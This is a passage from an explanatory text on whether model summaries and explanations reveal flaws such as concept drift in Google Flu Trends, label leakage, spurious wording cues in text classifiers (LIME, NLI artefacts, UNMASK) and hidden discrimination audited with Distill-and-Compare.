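Here P is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, and Q is the 45 searches' combined share of all searches. Logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), β₀ and β₁ are fitted constants, and ε is the error. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures on 42 later weeks that the developers had not used before.

The developers had also planned to read the list. They did not remove irrelevant searches in advance, partly because a top-ranked list with no connection to flu would have shown that the method was invalid. By their own classification, all 45 searches on the list had some connection to flu, but 19 of the next 55 had none. The 19 included searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with the flu season.

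These rejected searches were the best warning available. The developers had compared 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions), so many searches were bound to match the flu data by coincidence or because they follow the seasons. In *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*, Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017) used a public Google tool to find the 100 searches that best matched national flu figures from 2004 to 2009. Only 21 were about flu, and many of the others were about spring break, basketball and baseball's spring training.

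### What went wrong

The first failure came with the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which began in spring. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that the correlation with CDC figures fell to 0.29 during the first wave, even after they left out two weeks of intense media coverage. Correlations in the held-out season had been similar to those in the training seasons, which had suggested to the developers that the model was not overfitted.

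Cook and colleagues also grouped the model's searches by topic and volume. Complications of flu, such as pneumonia, accounted for 42% of the volume, while searches containing the word "flu" accounted for only 2%. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the model would have predicted from the flu figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the figures closely. A summary by volume would therefore have been more useful than a list of relevant terms, but its reader would still have had to ask whether people with flu would always search for pneumonia as often as in an ordinary winter.

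Google updated the model in September 2009 to use about 160 searches, most of them more directly about flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that this version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Its worst estimate, in the winter of 2012–13, was more than double the CDC figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* adds that the model put that season's peak three weeks late.

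Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates for 2007 to 2015 with the simple rule that this week's figure will equal last week's. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. The first two versions of Google's model also became less accurate the longer they were in use, as one would expect with concept drift.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think the model has been judged too harshly. Most earlier studies compared it with final CDC figures, which take weeks to complete, but officials have to act on provisional ones. Even by this fairer comparison, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures, excluding 2012–13, when it was far larger. The simple rule also has a lower average error than Google's model when it uses only provisional figures, at 0.27 points against 0.42.

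Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule's success partly to its simplicity. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, doubts this and asks whether the rule succeeds because it is adaptable instead. The rule starts again from a new CDC figure every week, so its errors cannot build up as people's habits change. If Castle is right, frequent correction against new data protects a model from drift better than simplicity does.

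### Would reading the list have helped?

Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, came closest to diagnosing the later errors from a summary. The team, which included members of Google's flu team and had access to the original search data, rebuilt the model and retrained it before each season. They measured each search's influence by removing it and recording how much the estimate changed. The rebuilt model greatly overestimated flu for 21 weeks in 2011–12. The most influential search in those weeks was "rsv", a different respiratory virus, which accounted for 24.5% of the estimate, compared with 17.5% for "flu symptoms".

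This explains the error well, but Lampos and colleagues already knew which weeks to examine. Someone reading a plain list of search terms beforehand might have accepted "rsv" as reasonable for a model of respiratory illness. They also thought that removing such terms by hand would not have been enough, because the model combined all searches into a single variable and so could not weigh them separately.

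Their most accurate model looked much stranger. It put similar searches into ten groups and learned a separate effect for each. During eight weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season, its most influential group centred on "nba injury report" and accounted for 62.3% of the estimate, while the main flu group accounted for 31.5%. Yet the model's average error for the season was only 9.4%, because searches about basketball injuries rise in winter and flu also came in winter that year. A reader who rejected the model because of the basketball group would have lost accurate estimates in an ordinary season, but the low error was no evidence that the model would work for an outbreak in summer.

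Other comparisons confirm that a model using less relevant searches can be more accurate. *Seasonal-adjustment Based Feature Selection Method for Large-scale Search Engine Logs* (2020) includes a test in which Google's 2009 method selected seven searches, all related to flu, and had an error of 92%. A rival method selected 99 searches, only six of them related to flu, and had an error of 45%, although its estimates followed the ups and downs of flu less closely than Google's. A third method, which selected only relevant searches, had the lowest error, 30%.

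Hansen and colleagues found a way to identify seasonal coincidences without relying on a reader's judgement. They averaged the flu figures for each week of the year and subtracted this average from the actual figures, leaving the part of flu activity not accounted for by the time of year. Searches by sick people should match this remainder well, while basketball searches should match it poorly because they follow the calendar. When the researchers ranked the 100 searches by how well they matched the remainder, 19 of the top 21 were about flu.

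Even this did not always improve the estimates. It gave the lowest error when a model used searches alone, but when the model also used past flu figures, searches that fitted the normal seasonal pattern gave the best results. Only three of the top five searches were about flu. Hansen and colleagues warned that such estimates would probably fail if flu departed strongly from its usual season.

Some causes of drift cannot be seen in a list of a model's search terms. In 2011, Google began suggesting additional searches to its users, which may have increased the number of flu-related searches by people who were not ill. The list would have looked the same before and after this change. Outsiders could not have checked it anyway because, as Katsikopoulos and colleagues note, Google never published the searches in its models.

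### Features that give away the answer

Summaries are more dependable at revealing leakage. A feature leaks the label if it contains information about the correct answer that the model would not have in real use. A held-out test misses leakage, just as it misses spurious patterns. *bioLeak* (2026) demonstrates this by adding a feature calculated from each person's own labels, which raised measured performance even though the split between training and test cases was sound.

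*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) reports that a global explanation uncovered label leakage in a model that classified water quality from sensor readings. The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, and combined the results over all cases. Columns that had been used to calculate the labels, and modified copies of them, received 99.7% of the total importance. The model had reconstructed the labelling rule, and its accuracy had hidden this. A shop could make the same mistake with consumer data by predicting purchases from a column that staff fill in only after a sale.

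The water-quality leak was easy to see because nearly all the importance fell on a known set of columns. SHAP divides credit among correlated features, so a leak copied across many features can look like several minor ones unless someone adds up their importance. A leak can also lie outside the named features. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a contest to identify marine animals from sound recordings, in which one team reached almost 100% accuracy using only the length, time stamps and order of the files. A summary based on pitch and loudness might not include these cues.

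Models can also learn misleading patterns from identifiers. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes a medical data competition in which patients' ID numbers helped predict who had a malignant growth. The numbers may have reflected something like the region a patient came from. An ID number in a rule is an obvious warning sign because nobody expects it to cause disease.

A developer can look for such columns before training a model at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) scores each feature by how well it predicts the label on its own. For each value v of a feature f, a lookup table predicts the most common class among the cases with that value. The share of correct predictions is

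L(f) = Σᵥ (nᵥ / N) × (share of the most common class among cases where f = v)

where nᵥ is the number of cases with value v and N is the total number of cases. Because L(f) is high for any feature when one class is common, the score is then adjusted:

L*(f) = (L(f) − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of the most common class overall. Suppose 300 of a shop's 1,000 customers buy a product, and a column records that 290 of the buyers, and nobody else, received a delivery message. The lookup table is right for 990 customers, so L is 0.99 and L* is (0.99 − 0.7) / 0.3, or about 0.97. Such a high score should lead the developer to ask when the column was filled in.

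A column of unique customer numbers always scores 1, even if the shop assigned the numbers at random, because each value occurs only once. The score can identify such columns but cannot distinguish a harmless identifier from one that leaks. It is also calculated for one feature at a time, so it would miss a leak that depends on a combination of features. An explanation of the trained model can show whether the model relies on the suspicious column.

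### Rules that rest on a few people

A held-out test measures how much accuracy a model loses through overfitting, but it does not identify the patterns responsible. The number of people a rule covers can help identify them, as the earlier example of pages with four fans shows. Suppose a third of people have a trait unrelated to any of the 55,814 pages. The chance that all four fans of a page have it is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, so if every page had four fans, about 690 pages would look like perfect predictors. With ten fans per page, the expected number falls to about one.

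A rule that covers only a handful of people needs checking on new people, however convincing it sounds. A shallow tree usually leaves such rules out, so it can look sensible even when the model it summarizes gives weight to hundreds of pages that matched the outcome by chance. To find those pages, a developer has to examine the model's own weights and how many people each weight is based on.

Resampling the training data can also help. If a rule appears in the explanation from one sample and disappears in the next, it may rest on chance. But the instability may come from the tree rather than the model, as in the cookbook example. To find out which, a developer can first keep the model fixed and resample only the data used to fit the tree. If the rules stay the same in that test but change when the model is retrained on new samples, the instability comes from the model.

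Resampling cannot reveal a temporary pattern. Every sample of the 2019 spending data comes from the same year, so a strong link with Square Cash would probably appear in nearly all of them. This would be evidence that the link is not an accident of the sample, but it would not show whether the link will last.

### When the explanation itself overfits

A surrogate learns from data, so it can overfit too. Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues give the extreme example of a table that memorises which individuals the model classifies as positive. The table has perfect fidelity on those individuals, but it will classify every new person as negative because none will match an identifier in it. It also contains no information about how the model reaches its classifications.

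A developer therefore has to measure both fidelity and f-fidelity on new people. For the conscientiousness model, such a table's fidelity would be within five points of that of the actual rules, but its f-fidelity would be zero, compared with 52.5% for the rules.

A developer should measure the surrogate's fidelity on people whose records were not used to train either the surrogate or the black-box model. A random forest can nearly memorise its training cases, so its classifications of those people may follow their individual labels more than any general pattern. If customers' habits change, the developer should measure fidelity again on recent records, because rules that matched the model on last year's customers may match it less well on this year's, even if the model hasn't changed.

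## Can a summary show that a text classifier relies on irrelevant wording?

Text data can have a problem similar to a leaked column. Certain words can appear alongside a label because of how people collected or wrote the documents, and a held-out test doesn't reveal this problem either.

### Message headers in 20 Newsgroups

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. They used 20 Newsgroups, the collection of internet posts behind the atheism classifier discussed earlier. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. They then explained single classifications with their own method, LIME, which deletes random words from a post, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The largest weights in the linear model show which words mattered most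 for that post.

The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were about atheism. Deleting the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

To measure the harm, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on 819 new web pages about each topic. It was right on 57.3% of them, not much better than guessing. They also trained a classifier on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. It did better on the web pages (69.0%) but worse on the held-out posts (88.6%), so a developer who compared the two on held-out posts would have chosen the worse classifier.

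A LIME explanation covers only one post. To summarise the whole classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues explained many posts and scored the importance of each word j as

I_j = √(|W₁ⱼ| + |W₂ⱼ| + … + |Wₙⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i. A program then picks a few posts for a person to read, each time adding the one whose explanation contains the most importance not yet shown. A word like "Posting", which affects many posts, is likely to appear early. In a user study, most people who saw such explanations picked the better classifier, but few faults are as obvious as treating "Posting" as a sign of atheism.

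### Giveaway words in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model classifies a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It correctly labelled about 53% of pairs in MultiNLI (MNLI), a later collection with more varied texts.

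To find the giveaway words, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Suppose a word appears in 2% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. By chance, about 0.67% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the real figure is 1.6%, the ratio is 2.4 and the PMI is about 0.88. The researchers added 100 to every count so that rare words would not fill the top of the list.

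The words most typical of contradiction included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat", while "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" were typical of entailment. The crowd workers had apparently taken shortcuts, often negating the premise to contradict it or replacing "dog" with "animal" to write something that had to be true. Gururangan and colleagues call such traces annotation artefacts. Deleting the easy pairs can create new artefacts. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels.

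A list of giveaway words describes the data, not any model trained on them. To test models, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences correctly classified 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with that, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

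Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the conclusion more directly. They took SNLI pairs that simple models had got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, but left the hypothesis as it was, including any giveaway words. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept giving the old label. RoBERTa, a neural language model they had trained on SNLI, gave the new label about 73% of the time, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs was 91%, so the artefacts may still have had some influence, but the model clearly used the premise.

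Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that artefacts suggest that a model might ignore the premise but do not prove that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Each model therefore needs to be tested separately.

### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

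Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for cues and the test of whether a model relies on them. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 training cases in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface cues. It writes each cue as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects faulty code. The program merges cues that are nearly the same.
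3. The program tests on 70% of the cases whether each cue goes with a label, and repeats the test on the other 30%. It keeps the ten best cues, judged by strength, coverage and how often the label is right when the cue is present.
4. The program looks at real cases where the cue is present but the correct label is a different one. A cue passes if the classifier still predicts the associated label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
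5. GPT-4o rewrites cases to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code from the first step confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B, which does not see the label, has to arrive at the same one.
6. The program measures how much the classifier's output changes between the original text and the edited text.

The third step measures strength by the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

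The odds ratio is the odds of a label among cases with a cue divided by the odds among cases without it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses contain a negation word, and 60 of these are contradictions. Of the other 900, 300 are contradictions. The odds of contradiction are 60/40 = 1.5 with a negation word and 300/600 = 0.5 without one, so the odds ratio is 3. UNMASK requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts of the data.

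The sixth step uses the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

Suppose the premise is "The shop opened at nine this morning" and the hypothesis is "The shop did not open this morning". The label is contradiction and the cue is the word "not". Changing the hypothesis to "The shop stayed shut this morning" removes the negation word but keeps the contradiction. If the classifier's probability of contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.80, Δp is −0.15, or −15 points. If it falls only to 0.94, "not" made almost no difference. Deleting "not" would be a bad test, because "The shop did open this morning" follows from the premise and a good classifier should change its answer.

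The result from a single pair could be due to chance, so UNMASK averages Δp over many pairs. It counts a cue as confirmed if the average falls by more than 3 points and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

### What the edits showed about two models

Ravuru and Srivastava trained RoBERTa and BERT, an older language model of the same kind, on MNLI and then applied UNMASK to both. GPT-4o proposed 625 cues, and ten reached the final tests. Edits confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same across three training runs of each model.

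| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp for BERT (points) | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
| Sentences share over half the words of the shorter one | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | both |
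| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
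| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

The odds ratio was a poor guide to how much the models relied on a cue. BERT's three largest changes came from word overlap, whose odds ratios were among the lowest. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was the only one that the edits did not confirm for either model.

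This result leaves open whether either model uses that cue, although Ravuru and Srivastava take it as evidence that neither does. The cue is rare, and only 27 edited pairs were available. The researchers calculated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. BERT's average change of −7.4 points was larger than for two of the confirmed cues.

A better example is the cue that combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, in which the cue's odds ratio was 5.39, and were tested on the same 78 edited pairs. BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 6.8 points on average, while RoBERTa's hardly changed. The correlation in the data was the same for both models, so it could not have shown which one relied on the cue.

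Even a correlation between a cue and a model's own predictions may not show that the model relies on the cue. All ten cues passed the fourth step for both models, including the four that the edits did not confirm for RoBERTa. RoBERTa predicted the associated label too often when these four cues were present, perhaps because of other wording that often appears with them. A surrogate's rule about one of these cues could therefore mislead, as the rule about age did in the running-shoe example. Someone who finds a suspicious word in a surrogate's rules should edit some texts before concluding that the model relies on it.

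Classifiers with practically the same accuracy can differ widely in how much they rely on irrelevant wording. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained many probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Some were trained to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, using data in which most surgeons were men and most nurses were women. Among probes with practically the same accuracy, changing the person's pronouns and first name moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. The effect mostly disappeared when the training data had equal proportions of men and women in each occupation, so a correlation in the training data can cause this reliance.

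HANS also provides evidence that BERT relies on word overlap. In every pair in this test, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. BERT was right on only 9.5% of one group of pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Retraining it with information about the discovered cues raised this to 55.5%, although results differed greatly between training runs. However, HANS may exaggerate the problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) found that a larger RoBERTa model was right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs without entailment but 93.6% of similar pairs from MNLI. The paper points out that HANS also tests grammar that is rare in MNLI.

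### When a word is part of the task

Joshi and colleagues distinguish words that are irrelevant to a label from words that are necessary but not sufficient for it. They consider the probability that replacing a word changes the correct label, and the probability that adding the word produces the label. Both are low for a film director's name in a review, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. Replacing "not" often changes the correct label, but adding "not" does not always make a review negative. A classifier therefore has to use "not", but should also take the rest of the sentence into account.

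UNMASK's edits suit words such as "not" because they leave the correct label unchanged. A classifier should respond to "not", so the edits test whether it still gives the same answer when another phrase expresses the same meaning.

The film review results should be read with this in mind. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to separate positive from negative reviews in two collections, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical filter kept ten cues for each, mostly lists of words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test. The edits confirmed none of them, with average changes of only −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

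Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words of praise and blame express what the classifier is meant to detect. If an editor replaces "superb" with another form of praise, the review is still clearly positive, and a good classifier should still label it that way. The result therefore shows that BERT did not depend on the particular words in each list, though it may still use such words. This result comes from one training run of one model.

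### Toxic comments and the worst group

CivilComments is a collection of comments on news articles that crowd workers labelled as toxic or not. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes a common fault in classifiers trained on such data. Hate speech often mentions protected groups, so these classifiers treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and flag neutral or anti-racist comments.

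The standard test for CivilComments uses worst-group accuracy, because average accuracy can hide faults that affect a small group. It forms 16 groups by combining the two labels with eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white.

BERT's average accuracy was 92.59%, but its worst-group accuracy was 58.97%. The worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, and BERT missed about 41% of them. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model misses toxic comments or flags harmless ones, so a developer should also report which group did worst.

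Someone usually has to choose these groups beforehand and label the comments by group, but UNMASK found many of them without such labels. Six of its ten cues contained identity words, and together they covered all eight identities except male and female. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by PMI instead, the top ten were all insults and covered none of the identities.

The researchers also used the cues to improve the classifier. They refitted only BERT's final layer, using a sample that contained, for each cue, equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without it. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.84%, close to the 70.1% that other researchers had reached with hand-labelled identities, while average accuracy fell to 90.99%. The same retraining with the PMI words gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.80%, or 68.19% if the words were first screened with UNMASK's statistical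 filter.

UNMASK's advantage depended on the retraining method. With a method that combines BERT with a small model trained only on the cues, worst-group accuracy was 69.34% using the PMI words and 65.96% using UNMASK's cues. Compared with the average of the simpler ways of finding cues, UNMASK's cues led to fewer false alarms but more missed toxic comments for all eight identities. The better choice depends on which of these errors does more harm.

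UNMASK can show that a classifier relies on a word, but a person still has to judge whether it should. The largest change, −66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are probably relevant to toxicity, just as "terrible" is relevant to a bad review.

### Several cues in one edit

When a comment contains several cues, UNMASK normally removes them all in one edit and attributes the whole change to each cue. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. All ten CivilComments cues passed this test for both models. In a stricter test on BERT, which removed one cue and kept the others, every cue except exclamatory words passed.

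Removing the cue "frequent use of 'you'", together with any other cues present, lowered the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned by 39.7 points. In *“You” Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested the word on its own by changing "they" to "you" in harmless comments from the same source and giving both versions to seven existing toxicity classifiers. The share of comments that the classifiers flagged changed by between −0.6 and +2.7 points. The classifiers and the measure were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the 39.7-point drop probably comes from other wording.

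Yue and Vance found a larger effect in Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model that they asked to label comments. It flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" or its forms and 51% of those with four or more. Rewriting the latter group in the third person lowered the share flagged by 12 points, so the model relied partly on the word itself. But that is less than a third of the 39-point gap, so most of the correlation seems to come from other things that accompany direct address, such as disagreement. A developer who looked only at the 12% and 51% would have overestimated how much changing the pronouns could correct the model.

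### How far the edits can be trusted

An edit is a fair test only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 did, including 45 of the 50 edits to MNLI pairs. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

Even a few failures can matter when the threshold is 3 points. If 10% of the edits weaken a contradiction and a good classifier rightly lowers its probability by 50 points on each, the average falls by 5 points. Such failures could not easily explain changes of 11 to 15 points. They also could not explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, because both received the same edits.

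Rewriting a text may also lower a classifier's confidence regardless of what the edit removes. If the original probability is 0.99, almost any change will be a decrease. Klein checked for this with placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, and found that they barely changed the scores. UNMASK has no such control, although the tiny changes for film reviews suggest that rewriting alone does not always have much effect.

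Some cues are hard to remove or replace without changing the content. Klein swapped the identity group in CivilComments comments and asked two language models to judge the results. Both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because changing the group changed the claim. But they accepted 93% of the edits that changed a person's gender in a biography.

Agreement with human editors does not guarantee a good test either. *LIBERTy* (2026) checks explanations based on language models' edits against two standards. The explanations did well against human edits, because people and language models both make small changes to the wording. They did badly when the researchers generated the texts from a known process and could work out what each text would have been if one factor had been different. In real comments, a change in the writer's subject might alter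 much more than the few words an editor replaces.

### Preference data without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a test collection for reward models. A reward model learns from human choices between answers and then scores a language model's answers. Each case in RewardBench2 has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

The steps found many cues. In the part of the collection that tests whether answers keep to the question, answers were more likely to be rejected if they had over 300 words (odds ratio 6.39) or more than three bullet points (6.11). In the mathematics part, chosen answers were more likely to contain the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" (22.7). In the safety part, answers that refused a request for personal information were much more likely to be chosen (161). This last cue is probably not a flaw in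 the data, since refusing may be the right answer.

The researchers describe these results as recovering known biases of reward models, but they did not test any reward model. The cues describe the answers in the collection. A reward model that favoured long answers would lose accuracy on the part where long answers tend to be rejected. Testing whether a particular model relies on length would require shortening answers without changing their content and checking whether the scores changed.

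In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed cues passed the statistical filter. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether this part has no surface cues or has cues their code could not express. The same limit applies to all of UNMASK's results. A topic, tone or style of argument rarely fits into one line of true-or-false code, so UNMASK could return an empty list even when a classifier relies on such a cue.

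## Can a summary reveal discrimination when race or sex is not an input?

A toxicity classifier can react to a group's name because the name is in the comment. But many models that score loan applicants, defendants or job candidates never receive race or sex as an input, and their makers may offer this as evidence that the models are fair. A summary that lists only a model's inputs would seem to confirm that the model is fair.

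### Use, proxies and unequal outcomes

A model can use a protected attribute directly, or it can use a proxy, such as a postcode in a segregated city. It can also give one group worse results than another, whether or not it uses either. Evidence about one of these three possibilities does not settle the other two.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains a related distinction in US law between disparate treatment, which involves a discriminatory purpose, and disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the purpose. The law forbids disparate impact only in certain areas, such as employment and housing. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company had required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many black employees. The Supreme Court found no discriminatory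 purpose, but held the requirement unlawful because the diploma had little to do with job performance.

The simplest measure of unequal outcomes is the gap in positive rates:

gap = P(ŷ = + | unprotected group) − P(ŷ = + | protected group)

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) trained a random forest on US census data to predict who has a high income. The model put 24.2% of men and 7.3% of women in the high-income class, a gap of about 17 percentage points.

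The gap between groups does not show how the difference arose. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for every defendant aged 24 or under. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the rule wrongly flagged African Americans at a rate about 10 percentage points higher than white people. The rule uses only age, but the African American defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants.

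Equal outcomes across groups do not prove equal treatment either. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) found that credit and income models adjusted to equalize outcomes still weighed features very differently from one group to another.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Distill-and-Compare* that deleting the race column leaves biased labels in the data, along with proxies for race such as income and education.

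Deleting a sensitive input such as sex can even widen the gap between groups. Goethals and colleagues used data on pupils at two schools to train a model to predict who would get above-average marks. The gap in favour of boys was 4.3 points with sex as an input and 11.5 points without it, although girls had higher marks on average. Girls did better than boys at each school, but more of them went to the school with lower marks. The model could partly correct for the effect of the school only when sex was an input.

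Deleting race from the inputs also makes bias harder to find, because the effect of race is then spread over many other features instead of appearing in one place where a developer can look it up. Tan and colleagues therefore include race and sex in the surrogate even when the black-box model never received them. This requires records of people's race and sex, which an auditor also needs to calculate the gap between groups.

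### How Distill-and-Compare works

Tan and colleagues designed their method for outside auditors who cannot run new cases through a black-box model. The auditor needs a table of past cases with the model's scores, the real outcomes and at least some of the features. The auditor trains a surrogate to reproduce the scores and a second model to predict the outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If a feature has different effects in these two models, the black-box model may be using that feature in a way the outcomes don't justify.

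Both are additive models, which have the form

g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant h₀ is the starting point, hᵢ is the curve for feature i, and hᵢⱼ is an optional term for a pair of features. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, g turns the probability into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the constant is −0.5, being 22 adds 0.6, five earlier offences add 0.7 and being female subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.7, a probability of 67%. A reader can plot each curve to see what the model adds or subtracts at every age or number of offences.

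The curves are built from many very short decision trees. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version of the algorithm that cycles repeatedly through the features. At each step, it fits a small tree on one feature to the error left by the earlier trees. The age curve is the sum of all the trees for age.

Tan and colleagues chose additive models because an auditor can subtract one from the other, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract two decision trees. If sᵢ is the surrogate's curve for a feature and oᵢ is the outcome model's curve, the difference is

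dᵢ(xᵢ) = sᵢ(xᵢ) − oᵢ(xᵢ)

A positive value means that the surrogate assigns more risk than the outcomes support. Before subtracting, the auditor has to put both models on the same scale. The Chicago Police score discussed below, for example, hardly tracks risk under 350 points but rises sharply with risk above that. For such scores, Tan and colleagues first transform the score so that equal steps in it correspond to equal steps in the log-odds of the outcome.

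To separate real differences from noise, they train both models many times on different parts of the data and calculate a 95% confidence interval:

dᵢ ± 1.96 √(Var(sᵢ) + Var(oᵢ) − 2 Cov(sᵢ, oᵢ))

Suppose the surrogate adds 0.20 for membership of some group and the outcome model adds 0.05, with variances of 0.0009 and 0.0016 and a covariance of 0.0005. The difference is 0.15, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. Because the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. But each interval applies to only one point on a curve, so an auditor who checks hundreds of points should expect a few false alarms.

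### Checks on two scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One was a rule for estimating whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They applied the rule to 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a surrogate on 40 features. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the rule is itself an additive model and all its inputs were in the data.

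The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The published data have 16 features, and the police say that the score uses eight of them. The surrogate received all 16, and its curves showed clear effects for those eight and were flat for the others, which include race and sex. The outcome model gave weight to the unused features, so they contained useful information that the score did not use.

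### What the method found in COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Tan and colleagues used data from the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request.

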